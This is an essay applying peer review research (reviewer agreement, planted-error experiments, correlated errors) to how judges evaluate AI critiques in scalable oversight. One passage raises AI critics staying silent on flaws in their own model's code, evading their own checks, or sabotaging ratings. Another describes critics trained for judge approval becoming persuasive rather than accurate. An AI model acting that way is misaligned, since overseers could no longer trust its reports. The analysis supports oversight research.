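# What peer review research teaches about judging AI critiques in scalable oversight

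## How judging an AI critique resembles judging a peer review

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate without help. In one such method, an AI model reads a piece of work, often another model's output, and writes a critique describing what is wrong with it. A judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the critique and decides whether to accept the work. Scientific peer review is similar in that an expert critiques a manuscript, and an editor who often knows less about the subject reads the critique and makes the decision. Researchers have been measuring how well peer review works since at least the 1970s, whereas experiments with AI critics are only a few years old. Some of the peer review findings may also hold for AI critiques, though others probably don't.

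### Why a judge might need a critique

Sometimes there is too much to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic code reviewer they built at OpenAI because AI systems write more code than people can read carefully. In other cases, people have plenty of time and still judge wrongly. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports on students who judged AI answers to problems about digital circuits. On seven problems where no model had matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgements labelled a wrong answer correct, apparently because the explanations sounded plausible.

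The hardest cases have no answer key. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. But inferring an AI system's behaviour in the world from laboratory tests is both fuzzy and hard, and experts can be confidently wrong about it.

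A critique helps by narrowing what the judge has to look at. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used AI critiques to help people find flaws in summaries. They state that the method assumes judging the critique is easier than judging the work. It is easier, for example, to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it. In one of their artificial tasks, a model has to choose true or false for each variable in a long logical formula so that every clause is true, and the critic has to name one clause that fails. The judge can check that clause and ignore the rest. But a critic who reports no errors gives the judge nothing comparable to check, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that programmers will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

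A judge who believes a critique without checking it will repeat the critic's mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online workers to decide whether sentences from an AI model were factually accurate, and looked at 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided workers were right 71.3% of the time where the fact-checker was right and 61.5% of the time where it was wrong. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts reached 86% in the first case but did significantly worse than unaided workers in the second, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided workers when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised workers, showing the fact-checker's full output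 and confidence lowered overall accuracy. The fact-checker was not purely a critic, since it sometimes argued that a sentence was accurate, but a judge can over-trust a critique in the same way.

Checking an answer does not always prevent the judge's mistakes either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that AI suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. How the judge uses the critique seems to matter a good deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges and found that a critic helped only when it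 was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its statements as claims to verify. Judges that treated the critic as a witness and merely summarised what it said got no benefit.

### Who corresponds to whom

In journal review, an author submits a manuscript to an editor, who may reject it at once or send it to referees. The referees, usually one to three experts in the field, work separately and often anonymously. Each returns a written critique and a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. The referees only advise the editor, who usually follows their recommendations but can ask for another opinion when they conflict or let the author answer a criticism. Large computer science conferences run the same process on a fixed schedule. Reviewers add numerical scores to their written critiques, and authors may reply. An area chair, a senior researcher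 in charge of a batch of papers, then reads everything and recommends a decision.

| Peer review | Oversight by critique |
|---|---|
| Manuscript | Output of an AI model |
| Author | Model that produced the output |
| Reviewer | Critic |
| Review | Critique |
| Editor or area chair | Judge |
| Rating of a review's quality | Rating of a critique's helpfulness |

The last row covers a different task from the row above it. Saunders and colleagues distinguish judging whether an answer contains flaws from judging, given the answer and a critique, whether the critique is valid and helpful. An editor can make the right decision about a paper while misjudging the review, for instance by rejecting a bad paper for a mistaken reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) separates these tasks. One party writes the critique, a second checks it for superficial or inaccurate remarks,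 and an area chair decides about the paper. Either of the first two can be a person or an AI model.

The analogy is imperfect. An editor is also a scientist, and the gap in expertise between editor and referee is rarely very large. Scalable oversight has to work with much larger gaps. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge could solve 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model that wrote both the answers and the critiques could solve 62.5%. One model also often fills two roles. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different instructions, which is a little like asking authors to referee their own papers.

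### Measuring critics and judges

Suppose a researcher plants one error in each of five paragraphs of a 20-paragraph manuscript. A critic objects to six paragraphs. Three of the objections identify planted errors, and the other three concern paragraphs without errors.

- The detection rate is the share of known errors that the critic reports: 3 out of 5, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of the critic's criticisms that are correct: 3 out of 6, or 50%.
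- The false-positive rate is how often the critic reports an error where there is none: 3 of the 15 sound paragraphs, or 20%.

Researchers use different denominators for the false-positive rate. Some divide the false criticisms by all criticisms, which would give a rate of 50% for the same three mistakes. Others measure the share of error-free manuscripts that receive any false criticism.

None of these figures settles which of two critics is better. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the paper on OpenAI's CriticGPT, asks the reader to choose between a critique that describes a serious bug but adds a false claim and one that offers only two minor quibbles. Trębacz and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of expected costs. For them the value of showing someone a criticism is

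P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct criticism saves a programmer an hour, checking any criticism takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. At the example's 50% precision, each criticism saves a net ten minutes on average. Below 37.5% precision, the critic wastes more time than it saves, however many errors it detects. More false alarms are acceptable from a critic that only supplies a training signal, since no programmer has to read them.

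To calculate a detection rate, someone has to know where the errors are. For most real manuscripts nobody does, so researchers often measure reliability instead, meaning how far repeated or independent judgements of the same thing give the same result. Let a second critic read the same manuscript and also object to six paragraphs, three of which the first critic had flagged. The two agree on 14 paragraphs out of 20: three that both flagged and 11 that both passed. That is 70%, which sounds respectable. But two critics who each flagged 30% of the paragraphs at random would agree on 58% of them on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, allows for this:

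kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently, which gives 0.48 on these numbers. Two studies may therefore report different levels of "agreement" only because they calculated it differently.

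Validity is how far a judgement or scale measures what it is meant to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it. If the second critic were an exact copy of the first, kappa would be 1, and the pair would still miss two errors and invent three. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, noting that models that consistently share an error never contradict one another, so comparing their answers cannot expose it. Low agreement is ambiguous too. At least one reviewer must be wrong when two give opposite verdicts on the same claim, but reviewers who list different flaws in a paper can both be right.

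In *The present and future of peer review*, Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) question the reliability of peer review because reviewers disagree, and its validity because they miss errors. Critics also doubt its predictive validity, which *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) describes as the relationship between reviewers' judgements and the later usefulness of the work. Rating the reviews themselves is even harder because, according to Aczel and colleagues, researchers have no agreed definition of a good review and no standard to measure one against.

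### Five questions about transfer

A finding about human reviewers should apply to AI critics only if the conditions that produced it also hold for AI critics. Five conditions seem especially likely to differ.

Extra critics, like extra referees, help most when they make their mistakes independently. Editors ask several referees partly in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If three critics each miss a given error half the time, independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If they always miss it together, it gets through half the time and the extra critics add nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this effect for AI judges with a standard formula, by which *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Its nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391 and so were worth about 2.2.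 *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that picking judges from different companies made little difference, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Critics may not behave as judges do, although *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports more overlap among AI reviewers than among human ones. A critic and a judge can also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows AI judges passing wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Human reviewers share training and prejudices too, so the difference is one of degree.

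It also matters whether anyone can later establish the truth. An experimenter who plants an error knows where it is, and running a program can settle an argument about a bug, but a referee's complaint that a paper contributes little may never be settled. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) deals with critiques that are similarly hard to settle. Its experts typically spent 5 to 15 minutes rating even a short one, and some subjectivity remained. Scientists as a group can wait for mistakes to be corrected. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the 19th century, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments of advanced AI may not allow for such late correction, because people could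 act on a mistaken assessment before anyone discovers the mistake. For any given kind of AI output, it therefore matters whether the truth will emerge in time to correct the judge.

A referee usually has little to gain from persuading the editor, though Aczel and colleagues mention reviewers who obstruct papers unfavourable to their own research or take ideas from confidential manuscripts. An AI critic in a debate has more to gain, because it wins or loses by the judge's verdict. A critic that runs on the same model as the author of the work it reviews might do better by staying quiet, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that their model is learning to avoid its own checks. Jain and colleagues raise the more distant possibility that future models will sabotage the rating process.

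Training can make a critic persuasive even when persuasion isn't the aim. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people, but a developer could instead reward a critic each time a judge rates its critique highly, and repeat this many thousands of times. Journals have never trained referees this way. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when training rewards human approval of AI research, the errors that survive will be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. The same could happen to critiques. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to value length and apparent effort above factual accuracy, and gave more credit to answers with several references. A critic that learned from such judges would presumably write long critiques with plenty of references, whether or not it had found any errors. A feature that distinguishes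 good human reviews from bad ones might therefore stop distinguishing good AI critiques from bad ones, so it matters whether training rewarded the critic for the judge's approval, and how strongly.

Finally, AI critiques are far easier to get than peer reviews. Aczel and colleagues suggest that journals could improve reliability by averaging over more reviewers, but editors already struggle to recruit the few they need. By contrast, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside users by October 2025, and Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on every sentence and took the majority verdict. Extra critiques help most when their errors are independent, and a human judge still needs time to read them.

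## Studies in which the same paper is reviewed twice

If a second set of reviewers would have decided differently about a paper, the first decision depended partly on who happened to review it. In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted published articles to the journals that had printed them, using fictitious authors and institutions. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles then went through review, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". But reviewers may have trusted unknown authors less, and a journal that rejects most submissions would probably have rejected most of the nine anyway. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has since run two better-controlled experiments, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers at the same time.

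### The NeurIPS experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly split the reviewers into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the necessary expertise. Each selected paper got at least three reviewers from each group. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not.

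*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment, run in 2021. This time the area chairs didn't know about the duplicates either. Submitting authors learned of the experiment just before they received their reviews, and had to answer the two sets separately.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
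| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptances that the other committee reversed | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If both had accepted that share at random, one would have accepted and the other rejected 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the time. Chance agreement was therefore 64.9%, and observed agreement was 77.0%, so

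kappa = (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.34

The two committees agreed on 77% of papers but reversed half of each other's acceptances, because they accepted few papers. They made 401 acceptances between them, and each of their 203 disagreements involved one, so 50.6% of acceptances (203 / 401) were reversed. Committees deciding at random would have reversed 77.3%. The same 203 disagreements were a much smaller share of the rejections, so a rejected paper had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. The committees agreed even less when they were more selective. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. Someone who uses critiques to approve a small fraction of AI outputs should likewise ask how many approvals a second judge would reverse, because that share can be large even when overall agreement is high.

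The 2021 agreement figure is slightly too high because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those, the disagreement rate is 26.6% and kappa is about 0.31. On the other hand, some authors replied in detail only to the committee that had scored their paper higher, which may have created disagreement that the reviewers didn't cause.

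*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that Cohen's kappa understates how much reviewers agree, and recommends alternatives such as Gwet's AC1. For the 2021 decisions, AC1 would be about 0.65, almost twice the kappa. But the choice of coefficient doesn't change the fact that the second committee rejected half of the papers the first accepted.

NeurIPS received over five times as many papers in 2021 as in 2014, but the experiments found no sign that its decisions had become less consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the experiment found 26.6%.

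### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well by looking up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.051, standard error 0.049). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

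That may be right, but accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Citations are also a rough measure of quality. Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their reviews correlated more strongly with citations (0.25) than their scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and also attracted citations. If so, a confident review may be better evidence that a paper is readable than that it is correct.

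### Agreement in other studies

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. For numerical scores, the average intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts, was 0.34. The 0.34 is probably too high, because small studies found more agreement than large ones, which suggests that small studies with poor agreement often go unpublished. An analysis that gave the large studies more weight produced 0.23. Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed no better than those in the social sciences, and hiding the authors' names made no detectable difference.

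More recent estimates are closer to the lower figure. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review, based on 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same ICLR paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027.

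Between 2023 and 2025, the variance among ICLR reviewers' ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as fewer papers received high ratings. Reliability depends on both, so reviewers can become less reliable at ranking papers even if they disagree no more than before. The same could happen with AI critics. If a model's outputs all become about equally good, critics will agree less about which are better, even if the critics' accuracy hasn't changed.

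Low reliability also limits how closely an AI reviewer can match human scores, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out. If a single human review has a reliability of 0.25, even a judge who knew the average score reviewers would give each paper would have a correlation of only 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with one reviewer's scores. In a sample of 60 ICLR papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores, and 0.14 between the scores of two humans. The AI reviewers may have been poor, but their weak agreement with humans isn't evidence of that, because the humans agreed about as weakly with each other.

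### Why reviewers disagree

Differences in strictness explain surprisingly little. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum:

score = quality that all reviewers perceive + this reviewer's leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency accounted for about 9% of the variation, and individual opinion for nearly half. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for every reviewer's leniency would reduce disagreement over grants by only about 1.5%. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) tried several such corrections on scores from a neuroscience conference. The correlation between reviewers was 0.16 before correction and stayed below 0.19 with every method.

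A reviewer's score may reflect a passing opinion rather than a lasting one. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked experienced grant reviewers to score short summaries of proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Reviewers in each comparison scored essentially the same text, so the correlation between the two rounds shows how much of their disagreement lasted. It averaged 0.52 for a summary that mentioned no weaknesses and between 0.31 and 0.47 for those that did. So about half or more of the disagreement was noise that did not recur when the same people scored again. However, only about 30 people rescored each type of summary that mentioned weaknesses, and reviewers may form steadier opinions of full proposals.

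Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in reviews by specialists than in reviews by generalists, though they had predicted less. Perhaps specialists notice more to disagree about, or funders send them the hardest applications. At ICLR, by contrast, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers who called themselves confident agreed more than those who didn't. Neither result shows whether expertise makes a verdict more accurate.

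Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions had differed. They got answers for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In another 45%, the area chair stood by the original decision, and in the remaining 7%, the area chair thought the other committee had been right. Some of the disagreements were about how much a contribution was worth. In others, only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

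### When reviewers disagree but are both right

A committee that finds an incorrect proof is useful because the other committee missed it. Bornmann and colleagues quote two researchers who defend disagreement on such grounds. Bailar saw too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too similar. Langfeldt argued that a panel may disagree because it represents a wide range of competent views.

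Suppose a statistician recommends rejecting a paper because of an invalid test, while a chemist recommends revising it because of a contaminated sample. Kappa counts this as a disagreement, but the editor has learned about two real faults. The editor has to combine the criticisms to benefit from them, because averaging the verdicts would obscure both. The NeurIPS chairs did something like this in 2021, when they accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. Under this rule, they rejected four papers that one committee had accepted.

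AI critics can complement one another too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports that the best of several AI systems found 71 of 100 planted errors, while all of them together found 93. The study did not measure false positives, which also accumulate when criticisms are combined, so combining them works only if the judge can tell which are valid. Different scores also don't necessarily reflect different perspectives, since the same reviewer might score a paper differently two weeks later.

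### What extra critics add

If reviewers make independent errors, averaging their scores cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviews when a single review has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.25, three reviews have a combined reliability of 0.50 and nine have 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. By this formula, the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they averaged 3.5 to 4.7.

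The same formula can estimate the reliability of one review from the correlation between two committees' average scores. For first-round scores at NeurIPS in 2021, that correlation was 0.575. With four reviewers per paper, which Huang found was typical, this implies a reliability of about 0.25 for one review, in line with the estimates from ICLR and the grant funders. In 2014 the correlation was 0.55, which implies about 0.29 with three reviewers. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, the correlation between two individual reviewers, after correction for leniency, is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. They treat this as consistent with the 0.55 they observed, but the 0.55 is a correlation between averages, and averages of three such reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75. Reviewers on the same committee seem to have shared opinions that the other committee did not hold, perhaps because they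 had read each other's reviews.

Spearman–Brown does not allow for shared errors of this kind. If each critic's errors have variance σ² and any two critics' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

With *n* independent critics, the error variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for *k* correlated critics gives the effective number of critics, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), the same formula by which nine AI judges counted as about two. If ρ = 0.5, ten critics are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number stays below two however many critics are added.

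It is easy to confuse *r* with ρ. The first is a correlation between scores, which may be high because the critics all recognise good work. The second is a correlation between errors. Scores alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose the quality of the papers has a variance of 1 and each critic's errors have a variance of 3:

| | Independent errors | Errors with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two critics' scores | 0.25 | 0.63 |
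| Reliability of ten critics' average, by Spearman–Brown | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Share of that average's variance due to quality | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Effective number of critics | 10 | 1.8 |

Critics with shared errors agree more and appear more reliable, but their average is a much worse guide to quality.

AI reviewers agree more than people do. In the 60-paper ICLR sample, two AI models' scores had a correlation of 0.49. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers made more consistent decisions than the NeurIPS committees had. In the simple model above, the correlation between errors cannot exceed the correlation between scores, so ten AI reviewers like those in the ICLR sample would be worth at least 1.8 independent ones. They could be worth many more if they agree mainly because they are right. Cortes and Lawrence worry that consistent mistakes might cause the same kind of paper to be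 rejected every time. When committees make different mistakes, an unusual paper rejected by one still has a chance with another.

Letting critics confer can raise their agreement without making them more accurate. On ICLR 2025 papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after rebuttal and discussion. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the score changes without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real rebuttals may correct mistakes, which the simulation could not capture. But at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during discussion. Researchers who let AI critics read each other's critiques should therefore measure agreement both before and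 after the exchange.

Adding more reviews, even independent ones, may improve decisions only slightly when many papers are close to the acceptance threshold. ICLR 2027 papers had about 3.1 reviews each. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that raising this to 3.9 would take another 33,000 reviews, or about fifty working years. The share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% would rise from 58.5% to 60.8%.

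### Giving reviewers an AI assessment

An editor could use AI to help the human reviewers instead of adding AI reviewers. In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans (2026) asks whether an editor with an AI assessment of a manuscript should show it to both reviewers, one or neither. The assessment might improve each reviewer's work, but if both read it, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate similar issues and miss the same problems. Showing it to only one can therefore be best, because the editor gets one reviewer with AI help and another who investigates independently.

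A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the editor averages two reviewers' scores, and each reviewer's errors have a variance of 1 without the assessment and 0.7 with it. The two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 if both read the assessment and are independent otherwise.

| Who reads the assessment | Error variance of the average | Average squared difference between the scores |
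|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| One reviewer | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Both reviewers | 0.53 | 0.7 |

In this example, giving the assessment to both reviewers makes each one more accurate but their average slightly less accurate. But if a better assessment more than halved each reviewer's error variance, showing it to both would be best, even with the same correlation. The same reasoning applies when two people use the same critique to judge an AI system's output.

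Reviewers may already be using AI privately, which *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 article in *Management Science*, calls "shadow AI". If their private tools make mistakes similar to those in the official AI assessment, their reviews may not be independent of it even if they never see it. Gans argues that sharing the assessment could then help by making reviewers rely less on those tools, though giving it to only one reviewer may still be better. Sharing it only after the reviews are in does not entirely avoid the problem, because reviewers who know what it will cover may investigate other things.

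Gans proposes that journals test these policies by randomly varying who receives the assessment and comparing how much the reviewers disagree. This might work even if journals don't know how good any manuscript really is. In the example, giving the assessment to one reviewer lowers the squared difference from 2.0 to 1.7. If the assessment only made reviewers more accurate, giving it to the second reviewer too would lower the difference by the same amount, to 1.4. A fall to 0.7 would suggest that the reviewers had started to share errors. The test depends on reviewers following the policy, and a journal may find it hard to stop a reviewer who isn't given the assessment from asking a chatbot for one.

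## Experiments that plant errors for human reviewers to find

Researchers measure how many mistakes reviewers overlook by inserting errors into a real or invented manuscript, sending it to reviewers and counting how many of the errors each review mentions. Comparing reviewers with one another does not give this number. Medical journals ran the best-known experiments with planted errors in the 1990s and early 2000s. On average, their reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

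### Three experiments at medical journals

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a manuscript and sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It reported a trial in which the drug propranolol seemed to relieve migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who responded mentioned about a third of the major errors, and about 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

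In the same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues reported that they had added eight errors to a paper the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. According to HowStuffWorks, a popular science website, the median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

The BMJ later ran a larger experiment to test whether training helps reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published trials of ways to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The 609 reviewers who agreed to take part, about half of those considered, received the papers one at a time over most of a year. Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review identified, and their counts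 agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91). Pairs of editors who rated the overall quality of the same reviews agreed less well (0.65).

| | Manuscript | Reviews | Serious errors planted | Found by a typical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | Invented trial | 203 | 10 | 3.4 (34%) |
| Godlee and colleagues | Altered paper | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three altered trials | 418–522 per paper | 9 in each | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 (29–33%) |

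Reviewers varied widely around these averages. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, gives a standard deviation of 1.8 to 1.9 for the BMJ figures, so finding one major error or four was fairly ordinary. Houghton reports that reviewers found only about one of the five minor errors. Smith (2006), a former editor of the BMJ, recalled in *Peer review* that no reviewer in these studies had found every error in a paper.

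### Rejecting a paper without finding most of its errors

BMJ reviewers noticed some kinds of error much more often than others. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers caught biased randomisation most often in all three papers. A trial is a fair comparison only if chance decides who gets which treatment, and reviewers of medical trials presumably learn to check this first. The BMJ reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

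Schroter and colleagues thought the altered papers were poor enough to reject. Among reviewers who went on to review at least one more paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first one, even though they had found fewer than three of its nine major errors on average.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a paper. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, independently, the chance of finding at least one is

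1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%

Real reviewers do somewhat worse than this kind of calculation suggests, because careless reviewers tend to miss everything. In Godlee's experiment, if every reviewer had a 25% chance of finding each of the eight errors, about 10% would find none, but 16% actually found none. Still, a reviewer can easily reject a paper that is full of errors. If the paper has only one serious error, the same reviewer misses it 70% of the time. An AI system's output may well be sound apart from one subtle bug, and then the detection rate for individual errors is a better guide than the share of reviewers who rejected a badly damaged paper.

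The rejections also don't show that the planted errors caused them, because reviewers for selective journals often recommend rejecting papers that have little wrong with them. To find out whether the errors made a difference, a researcher would have to send the unaltered paper to a second group of reviewers and compare the rejection rates. The unaltered paper would also help measure false positives. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a detection rate of 100%, and counting only the planted errors would not penalise the unfounded objections.

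Reviewers who found fewer errors were less likely to reject the paper. In Baxt's experiment, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who recommended revision had found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance had found 17%. At the BMJ, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject it.

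### Errors that reviewers noticed but did not report

These experiments count only the errors reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer may notice an error without mentioning it. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, reviewed the BMJ's paper with eight errors without knowing it was part of an experiment. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls telling the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. Greenhalgh suspects that many other reviewers did the same. The BMJ never took up the offer, so even if all three flaws were planted, the review would have scored three out of eight.

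Reviewers who stop early may be following good practice. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises reviewers who find a fatal flaw to stop, describe it, and tell the editor that they did not review the rest. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

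Early stopping cannot explain all the missed errors. A reviewer who recommends acceptance has not stopped because of a fatal flaw, and in both Baxt's experiment and the BMJ's, the reviewers who did not reject the paper reported the fewest errors. Careful reviewers who rejected it may have found more errors, then stopped before finding them all. Reviewers therefore probably noticed more than 30% of the errors, but nobody knows how many more.

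Reviewers' effort also affects how many errors they find, and the experiments may have raised or lowered it. The BMJ's reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which could have made them more careful because someone was checking, or less careful because nothing depended on the result. Some looked up the original articles. A few of these then assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and searched harder. Reviewers may also search harder when they dislike a result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which reviewers found more errors in a paper that reported no difference between treatments.

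A judge who has only the critique won't learn of an error it leaves out, whether the critic overlooked the error or noticed it and didn't report it. But the two problems have different remedies. If the critic stopped early, the judge can ask for a complete list, which would take a busy professor an afternoon but an AI critic very little effort. If the critic cannot see the error, asking for a longer list will mostly produce false criticisms.

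### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones if they clash with the rest of the paper, or harder if the experimenter has hidden them well. Measuring how many natural errors reviewers find would help, but then someone else has to identify the errors.

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) did this for a narrow class of faults. They collected 119 reports of randomised trials as first submitted to journals, together with the journals' reviews. Pairs of experts then checked nine items in each manuscript. Eight came from CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report should include, such as how the researchers randomised patients and what harms the treatment caused. The ninth was whether the authors had switched the trial's main outcome after registering it.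 The experts judged 421 of the 1,071 items inadequate.

The journals' reviewers had complained about 80 of these 421 items (19%), even though each manuscript had 2.5 reviewers on average and a complaint from any of them counted. They had also complained about 131 of the 650 items that the experts considered adequate (20%). A reviewer's complaint was therefore no evidence that an item was inadequate by the experts' standard.

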